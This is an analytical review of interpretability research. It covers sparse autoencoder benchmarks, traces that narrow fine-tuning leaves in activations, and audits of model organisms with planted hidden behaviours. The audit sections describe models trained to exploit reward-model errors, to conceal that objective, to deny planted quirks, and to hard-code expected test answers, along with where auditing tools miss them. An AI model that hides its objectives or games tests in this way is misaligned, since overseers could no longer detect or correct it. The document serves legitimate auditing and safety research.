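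TopK scored almost perfectly on the equal-frequency data, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. BatchTopK's failure on the same data must come from how it selects latents or how it trains. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the simple data, because on a real model TopK had no clear advantage over random baselines. But that comparison did not measure recovery, so it can't show whether TopK also finds more true features in a real model.

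### Why autoencoders find frequent features first

In the realistic version, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. A latent devoted to one of the rare features would hardly reduce the loss, and the training data would contain few examples to learn it from, with the rarest features appearing about three times in a million samples.

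The effect resembles popularity bias in knowledge graphs, where a model can score well by handling a few heavily linked entities. It matters when researchers look for the feature behind an unusual behaviour, because that feature is probably rare in ordinary text. An overall recovery rate hides the difference, so testers should report recovery separately for common and rare features.

BatchTopK failed when all features were equally common, so frequency cannot explain that failure. The overlap between directions partly explains it, because overlap lets an autoencoder reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions.

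### How good a match chance produces

In 100 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine close to zero, but 3,200 latents provide many chances of a closer match. If q is the chance that one random direction has a cosine above x with a given feature, ignoring the sign, then

chance that the best match exceeds x = 1 − (1 − q)^3200

For x = 0.36, q is about 1 in 4,500, which makes the result about one half. So the best match to a planted feature typically has a cosine of 0.36 even if the autoencoder has learned nothing. An average cosine of 0.4 would be barely better than chance. The 0.8 threshold is safe, because a random match that close is practically impossible in 100 dimensions.

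The same arithmetic shows why good reconstruction is weak evidence. A step-by-step search could subtract from x its projection onto the closest direction in a random list, then repeat with the remainder. A direction with a cosine of 0.36 removes 0.36², or 13%, of the squared length. If every step removed the same fraction, 20 steps would leave 0.87^20, or about 6%. Random directions could then explain roughly 94% of an activation, compared with 71% for the trained autoencoders. An ordinary encoder would do worse than this search because it chooses all its latents at once.

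Another weakness of a best-match score is that it lets one latent count for several features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses two scores that address this. One pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine, and reports the average cosine. The other, *uniqueness*, finds each latent's closest feature and divides the number of different features found by the number of latents.

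Suppose there are three planted features at right angles to each other and three latents with these cosines:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Latent 1 mixes A and B, and latent 3 nearly duplicates latent 2. The best matches for A, B and C are 0.75, 0.66 and 1.00, which average 0.80. One-to-one matching can use latent 1 only once, so B has to be paired with latent 3, and the average drops to (0.75 + 0.10 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.62. Uniqueness is 2/3 because latents 2 and 3 both have C as their closest feature.

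One-to-one matching stops this double counting, but it barely lowers the chance score of 0.36, because each feature has several random directions almost as close to it as the best one. Random directions score even higher on uniqueness alone. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 features and a recommended size of 4,096 latents, they would score about 0.88, because few of them would share a closest feature. Testers should score a random set of the same size and report it next to the trained result.

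One-to-one matching also works between two autoencoders, so it can be used on real models without an answer key. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B and matched their latents to those of one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With BatchTopK, 2% of latents matched closely after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction and several standard scores were already close to those of the 500-million-token version.

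A latent that reappears in a second autoencoder could still be wrong, since both can produce the same error. They may also share a latent because they started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that one autoencoder's decoder directions had moved little from their starting points by the time its reconstruction was nearly as good as it would get. A comparison between runs is therefore more convincing if the runs start from different random weights.

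### Random baselines on a real model

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three baselines with part of the autoencoder fixed at random:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction stays random, but the encoder learns when to activate it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
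- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each latent stay random, while its threshold and direction are learned.

They trained all of them on 500 million tokens and compared them on three tests of the latents. For *interpretability*, a language model used a latent's automated description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. *Sparse probing* looked for a single latent that could classify text, for instance by whether a review was positive. *Causal editing* swapped latent values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak.

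The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. On sparse probing the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. These figures take the best baseline separately for each test, and no single baseline achieved all three. The BatchTopK results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B show the differences:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
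|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions at random from a distribution with the same overall shape as the real activations, so the directions partly reflected the data. With directions drawn uniformly from all possible directions, the frozen decoder's probing score was 0.67.

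*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) had earlier randomised the network instead of the autoencoder, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. The autoencoders produced about equally interpretable latents whether the transformer was random or trained. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a latent that detects one word can be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

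### What near-equal scores do not prove

According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, some interpretability researchers accepted the random-transformer result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring. The commenter was also unsurprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. On this view, the interpretability score measures real features of the data, but not what the network has learned to compute.

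Each of the frozen baselines still learns a good deal, and the soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom to do so. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match expected by chance among 73,728 latents would have a cosine of only about 0.09. This baseline could therefore learn rough versions of many features, so its scores do not show that random directions are enough.

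Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the highest possible cosine with such a feature from 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Evidently, an autoencoder can achieve these scores without close alignment with true features, though rough alignment may still help.

Nearly equal scores can still differ significantly. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen autoencoders across two models and several layers and designs. The trained ones did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the remaining ones could easily have missed real differences.

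A test may also give two autoencoders similar scores because it is insensitive to the differences between them. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every BatchTopK version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so we can infer little from these scores about what any of them learned.

Another possible defence is that groups of latents may represent a concept together even if no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues reply that this would undermine the usual applications, in which researchers label and manipulate latents one at a time. They also repeated sparse probing with the five best latents instead of one, and the trained autoencoders beat the best baselines by 3% to 8%, a modest but consistent advantage. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a verdict against the method.

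### More realistic planted data

The features in the 3,200-feature test were independent, unlike concepts in language. SynthSAEBench adds three kinds of structure to its 16,384 planted features. Some tend to be active together. Others form trees, so a feature for "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Features on the same branch can exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. The activations have 768 dimensions, and random directions would have a best match of about 0.15.

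Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five sparse autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka recovered features best, although it reconstructed activations poorly. They also used F1 to measure how well each latent detected its closest feature. F1 is high only if a detector misses little and raises few false alarms. Matryoshka's best F1 was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information that the autoencoders missed.

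Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time like the step-by-step search described earlier, had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted directions overlap more, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well. They were apparently using chance overlaps between directions, a shortcut that improves reconstruction without recovering the planted features.

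Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same planted data and got a different ranking. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested, did best, and Matryoshka came last. The two groups used different training settings and different matching scores, so a ranking on planted data depends on more than the design.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an autoencoder that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This is reasonable but not certain, because planted data can also be harder than real data. Their autoencoders have only one latent for every four features, which rewards mixing features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because real models probably also have more features than any autoencoder has latents, but nobody knows the true ratio.

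### Testing the scores with broken and perfect autoencoders

Planted features can also test the standard scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for autoencoders. Two are versions of sparse probing, one with five datasets and the other with 113, and two others are interpretability and causal editing. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents most important for recognising one profession and tests whether the classifiers for other professions still work.

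Chanin took a trained autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and made two degraded controls. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent activated at the right times but had another latent's direction. The other had entirely random weights and about as many active latents as the original.

| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, standard | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
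| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random autoencoder scored below the trained one on all six measures, so the trained one had clearly learned something. The random one still scored far above guessing on sparse probing, so without this control a researcher could mistake a similar score for a sign of a weak but useful autoencoder. The evidence from targeted probe perturbation is weaker than it looks in the table, because the trained autoencoder's score varied by about 0.029 between repeated runs.

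The sparse probing and interpretability metrics did not detect the shuffled decoder because they depend only on when latents are active. This helps explain why the autoencoder with a frozen decoder, whose encoder was still trained, did well on sparse probing but fell well behind on causal editing, which uses the decoder.

To check against known answers, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench's planted data and added an oracle whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most frequent features in direction and activity. This check could not cover causal editing, which needs a real language model, or interpretability, which needs real text. Chanin ranked the trained autoencoders by each of the other scores and measured how well each ranking agreed with the ranking by one-to-one matching, on a scale from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect agreement).

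Sparse probing did best, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 when the task involved only features that the autoencoders had room to learn. But it hardly separated the better autoencoders. With 16 latents, nearly all of them exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting single features, while their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. As a negative control, Chanin also used rarer features, which the autoencoders were not expected to learn. With these features, the correlation for single features was at most 0.23 on the main data but about 0.7 on two variants, one with more frequent features and the other with more variable strengths. An autoencoder can therefore score well on sparse probing for a feature that none of its latents represents, if other latents tend to be active at the same time as the feature.

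At the usual setting, which removes ten latents, targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with autoencoder quality. Spurious correlation removal scores had a correlation of 0.65, but the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When 500 latents were removed, the correlation for spurious correlation removal fell to −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. At that setting, both scores also fell as training progressed for autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, although their reconstruction kept improving.

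Chanin recommends abandoning both scores and considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable of the six. But the shuffled decoder got a perfect score on that version. Researchers checking whether a latent's direction is right therefore also need a test that uses the decoder, such as causal editing.

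## Traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations

Planted features in synthetic data have exact answers, but they are not behaviours of a language model. To plant a behaviour, researchers usually *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on new examples. Most model organisms come from *narrow* fine-tuning, where all the examples concern one topic or task. This takes little compute and installs the behaviour reliably, but it can also leave traces in the model that make the behaviour easy to find.

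*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how Slocum trained models on invented documents to make them believe false facts, intending to use the models to test auditing methods. The models brought up the false facts in only loosely related conversations, which made the test too easy. Two other researchers then used the logit lens and found signs of the false facts in the models' activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this observation into a method and tested it on many model organisms.

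### Reading the difference between two models

One of their model organisms is a version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents with false tips for baking cakes. The method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, compares it with its base model, which here means the same model before the cake training:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations h at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
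3. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the passages. For token position j, this gives

   δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ in the base model)

4. Convert the five averages into words.
5. Add one of the averages, scaled up, to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers unrelated prompts. This is called *steering*.

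Averaging largely cancels out the differences that depend on the passage, leaving whatever the fine-tuned model adds to its activations regardless of the text.

For step 4, a technique called Patchscope gave the best results. It gives the model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with the average difference, and the model tends to continue with a word that matches that difference. For the cake model, the top word was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%. Other words on the list included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

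### How much the readings helped an agent

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built from seven language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters:

| What the training planted | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, from invented documents | 20 | Wrong advice on baking cakes |
| Broad misbehaviour, from bad advice on one subject | 6 | Risky financial advice |
| A guessing game with a secret word | 6 | Gives hints about "leaf" without saying it |
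| A preference, from lists of numbers | 1 | Loves cats |

The researchers gave the readings to an investigator agent built on GPT-5, which had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also ask the fine-tuned model and its base model a few questions. A chat-only agent could question both models but received ordinary answers in place of the readings. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A description had to identify the broad objective to get a 2 and give specific details to get a 4.

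| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with readings therefore did more than twice as well on the broad objective. Minder and colleagues also report that it did over 30 times better on details, but the denominator of that ratio is very small, since success on one organism out of 33 would be 3%. It is safer to say that chatting almost never revealed the details and that the readings helped reveal them in just under a third of cases.

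The cake model shows why details are harder to identify. The agent said that the model had been fine-tuned for "technical culinary instruction", and this answer scored a 3. In a reply on the forum post that preceded the paper, one of the researchers reports that steering the base model with the difference made it write scientific-sounding documents about cakes, but without the false facts. So the trace seems to carry the theme and style of the training documents more than the beliefs they planted. A useful control would be a second model trained on accurate documents about baking. If its readings looked the same, the readings would be evidence of what subject the model was trained on, but not of the planted falsehoods.

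*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction for guessing-game models, scoring the secret word separately from words such as "hint" and "secret", which show only that the model is concealing something. These models are poor evidence for the value of activation readings because they openly talk about the game. Minder and colleagues' chat-only agents did very well on these guessing-game models.

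### Why a constant trace appears

Minder and colleagues propose that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake training is about baking, so the model can improve its predictions a little by favouring words related to baking, whatever the preceding text. This would hurt its predictions on ordinary text, but the training contains no ordinary text to correct the bias.

If this is right, removing the trace should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, they ran the base and fine-tuned models side by side. At each token, they changed the fine-tuned model's activation only along the direction of δ, where they gave it the base model's value:

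new h = h_fine-tuned − P (h_fine-tuned − h_base), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

For example, if the fine-tuned activation measures 5 along the "cake" direction and the base activation measures 1, the new value is 1. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

Averaged over three false facts, the prediction error on the training documents rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected, but rose slightly in Gemma. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with directions taken from the differences between random pairs of activations. These had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma they raised the error on ordinary text about as much as the cake direction did. Fine-tuning had apparently changed Gemma so much that restoring the base model's values in any direction disrupted it. The evidence for overfitting is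 therefore good for two of the three models.

Other experiments also fit the explanation. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace, although it also weakened the false beliefs. Most of the organisms were made with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but training all the weights left a slightly stronger trace.

The cat-loving model is harder to explain. It was trained on number sequences with no visible connection to cats, yet its readings included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". A theme shared by all the training examples may still be responsible, but it would have to be one that people cannot see. The experiments on the cause of the trace covered only models trained on false facts.

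### Mixing in unrelated text

If the trace appears because every training example has the same theme, adding examples without that theme should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text. Even 4,000 passages made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text as documents, steering had little effect.

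Mixing web text into the training data from the start discourages a constant bias towards baking, because that bias makes the model less accurate on the web text. Simply training on fewer documents does not discourage it.

The remedy also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, by an amount that varied between models. Minder and colleagues measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a comparison of true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace but noticeably weakened belief. Belief weakened much less in the two other models. Qwen3 1.7B kept its false beliefs fairly well, but some related words remained in its readings at every ratio.

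Mixing in ordinary chat data was also less effective for models trained on bad advice. The models still often misbehaved, and an agent with readings still did better than a chat-only agent that could ask 50 questions.

### Traces that remain after mixing

An agent's failure shows only that this agent could not use these readings. A weaker trace remained even in the models trained with twice as much web text as documents, where δ still had about half its former effect on how well the model predicted the false-fact documents.

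*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that could still read the trace after unrelated text was mixed into the fine-tuning data. It compares the *logits* of the original and fine-tuned models, which are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. At every mixing ratio tested, up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, it found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent using it received higher grades. Minder and Dumas, who had helped propose mixing as a remedy, also worked on this paper.

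Logits can reveal changes far too small to notice in what a model writes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but the token's logit has risen by about 2.3. If this happens in thousands of such sentences, "cake" will rank near the top of the count. The Activation Difference Lens, by contrast, needs a strong signal in the average activation.

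Some traces have nothing to do with the planted property. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code, Kocher and colleagues found a group of boosted tokens that were nearly all fragments of words in capital letters. They traced these to the capitalised headings in the invented documents. A detector could learn to recognise such headings and correctly flag every model trained on these documents without learning anything about their content.

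Mixing in chat data can also add a trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as giving lower doses to Asian patients. Without mixing, every training method scored at least 0.989 on the Activation Difference Lens, where 1 means that no relevant words appear, so there was almost no trace to remove. But after they mixed in chat data, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning was in bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The bullet points came from the chat data, which was full of formatted lists.

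Fine-tuning probably left so little trace in the medical models because they learned only which answer to choose. The cake model, by contrast, had to predict whole documents about baking, so a constant bias towards that subject helped it.

### Less revealing model organisms

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly how planting affects readability. They used seven training methods to build 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, because otherwise a model might be harder to read only because its quirk was weaker.

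Their results cast doubt on mixing in unrelated training data as a general remedy. They used *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons between models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, mixing clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

Weaker planting may explain part of the larger effect that Minder and colleagues found, especially in Llama, but it can hardly explain all of it, since the other models kept most of their false beliefs. The two groups also used different models and read activations in different ways. One of the datasets that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in contained many duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended.

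Two other approaches more often made quirks harder to read. In one, Szablewski and colleagues altered some of OLMo 2 1B's public training data to include the quirk, then repeated a stage of the model's original training with the altered data. The resulting models were among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. In the other, they trained a clean model on answers from a model organism built from a different base model. The oracles found the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second model learns the quirk from fairly ordinary answers rather than from the artificial training data.

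Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of its base:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one of the medical models, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it became too rare only at 0.6 or below. Averaging also restored much of the medical accuracy lost in training. However, it may not hide a trace like the cake model's, because it would shrink the difference in activations without necessarily changing its direction, and the Activation Difference Lens rescales each difference before reading it. The medical models had almost no trace to begin with, so they could not be used to test this.

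A model organism that is harder to read is not necessarily more realistic, because nobody knows how readable a naturally learned quirk would be. Narrow training can also make a quirk harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Some tools may therefore look worse than they are when tested on models that have lost general knowledge.

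### When the trace is a real discovery

Companies deploy narrowly fine-tuned models. Cloud and Slocum point out that customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can train and deploy their own. The provider of such a service has the base model, and so does anyone who examines a fine-tuned copy of a public model, so they can use the trace as evidence of what the model was trained on. A strong signal alone is therefore not a good reason to discount a tool's success on such models.

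The auditor doesn't need the model from immediately before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on false-fact models, using the version from before chat training as the base. The difference in activations then included all the effects of chat training, yet the agent did about as well. That makes the method more practical, but it also shows how much the narrow training stood out against a much broader change.

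The trace becomes a shortcut when the model organism stands in for a model that learned an unwanted behavior during broad training. It then results from how testers built the model, much as the inverse links in FB15k resulted from how Freebase stored facts. Minder and colleagues found no clear trace when they compared three ordinary chat models with their versions from before chat training. This comparison is a little unfair to the method because chat training has no distinctive vocabulary, so it is unclear which words would count as relevant. Models adapted to interpret food, medical or satellite images are a better test because each has a definite subject. Their traces were faint but sometimes let an agent identify the subject.

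One commenter on Cloud and Slocum's post argued that all training after the first stage on web text is narrow to some degree. If so, some traces should appear in deployed models too, and the results for the image models suggest they do. But a high score on the cake model would be weak evidence that a tool could find them.

Access to the base model is a separate advantage. When Minder and colleagues applied Patchscope to the fine-tuned models' activations alone, it generally revealed much less than when they applied it to the differences between the fine-tuned and base models' activations. Szablewski and colleagues also found that their tools worked better with a base model for comparison, but they note that many of the most advanced models have no natural one. A developer may have saved versions from every stage of training, but if a habit developed gradually, no single version marks the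 point before it began. Testers should therefore report results obtained with the base model separately from those obtained without it.

The method also needs testing on other kinds of planted behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that Minder and colleagues did not test backdoors that only a trigger activates. Such a backdoor might leave little trace on ordinary text. Control models are also important. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces another way to compare a fine-tuned model with its base. When tested on models with no fine-tuning difference, this method produced no false positives.

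## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

An alignment audit checks whether a language model has objectives or habits that its developer would not want. Auditors can read the model's activations, question the model, have it play other roles, or search its training data. Testers can compare these methods by planting a behaviour in a model, although some methods may work only because of traces left by the planting.

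### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, ran an audit at Anthropic as a blind game. They invented 52 errors in *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One error was to give any recipe a higher score if it contained chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on synthetic documents that described all 52 errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly give them high scores, so Marks and colleagues concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

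Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After they had explored it freely, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data answered correctly, while the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

The training data largely revealed the answer. A team that found the documents about reward models could read the list of errors there, or prompt the model for all its information about them. The fastest team found the documents after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features, one of which was most active on the documents about reward models.

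As a baseline, Marks and colleagues later searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the model, and found the documents equally well. The team's success is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder had extracted something the model was hiding.

The autoencoder did better in another test. A search for passages similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues turned these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is better evidence for the tool, although the experimenters already knew what they were looking for.

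The planted documents may also have made the model easier to question. When given an empty prompt, the model revealed information about the reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. In a comment on the post, Marks calls this an artefact of the training and expects the rate would be close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data. The teams' results are only four data points, and just one team lacked the training data. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

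### Fourteen behaviours planted in two ways

Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an investigator agent and used 56 models with planted behaviours instead of one. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every answer. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, depend on the context.

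Half of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents about a fictional model that had it, and the other half from transcripts of conversations in which a model displayed it. A second stage of training, either weaker or stronger, then taught the models not to admit the behaviour. Before this stage, the document-trained models admitted it in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for the transcript-trained models, whose training data contained examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

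The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. *Black-box* tools use only the model's text, while *white-box* tools read or change its activations. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool. It made up to ten predictions at the end of each run, and another language model counted the run as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

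The results changed between versions of the paper, partly because of a mistake in planting the behaviours. The developers scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In 2,240 of them, about a fifth, the model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. All but five of these came from models with the stronger training against admissions, because that training included user messages among its examples. Like the capitalised headings in the documents about cakes, this fault could have given those models away. The developers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The agent's success rate with chat alone fell from about 37% in the March announcement to 35.5% in the revised paper.

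### Black-box tools did best

The most effective tools were black-box tools that used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them, and gave the agent the results. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools helped less, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one kind of planted model, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on another. One might have expected white-box tools to have an advantage, because the second stage of training had taught the models to resist questioning but not tools that read activations.

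White-box tools made a large difference on some behaviours. One document-trained model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations. But it also succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so finding this behaviour did not require access to the activations.

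How a behaviour was planted mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting the behaviour, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with only the first group would have made the tools look far more useful.

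The best tools seem to have worked partly by getting models to reproduce the data used to plant their behaviours. One tool has the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that praises Anthropic researchers often wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the trigger. The agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with this tool, but rarely with chat alone. Another tool has the model continue a piece of raw text. It was especially effective on models whose behaviours were planted by training on documents, which are also raw text. Like activation traces, these tools might do much worse on a behaviour that emerged from broad training.

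### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools produced good evidence in standalone tests but did not help the agent. AuditBench calls this the *tool-to-agent gap* and gives several reasons for it.

Agents often left their tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never used it. A text-completion tool that generated its own prompts reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the basic version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

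Other tools distracted agents. Petri, an automated tester that puts a model through many scenarios, supplied written summaries of its findings. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and much of their questioning followed hypotheses taken from the summaries. Another tool steered the model's activations towards honesty, but the steered model often admitted to misbehaviour it did not have. On the document-trained models with the weaker training, success was 5 points lower with Petri than with chat alone, and 11 points lower with honesty steering.

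Agents also misread good evidence. One model with a planted behaviour becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features in this model related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

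Part of the gap comes from how the developers measured standalone performance. In one of their two standalone tests, the grader knows the planted behaviour and judges whether each output would help someone who does not. Features about programming contests are an obvious clue to a grader who knows about the cheating, but an agent sees them among many others and has to work out what they mean. The developers acknowledge that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier. A tool can therefore score well on this test by producing clues that an auditor might miss.

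### What ten guesses can earn

An agent with ten predictions does not need to be right very often. If each prediction names a different behaviour and the model has only one, the chances of being right add up:

chance of success = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀

An average chance of 3.55% per prediction is therefore enough for a success rate of 35.5%. The agent receives no penalty for the nine or ten wrong predictions.

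The 14 behaviours are also public. Someone who had read the list could name ten of them at random and be right 71% of the time (10/14) without examining any model, compared with 58.0% for the agent with the best tool. Even five random choices from the list would match the agent's result with chat alone. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released in 2025, before the list, so it can't have learned the list in training, though later models may have.

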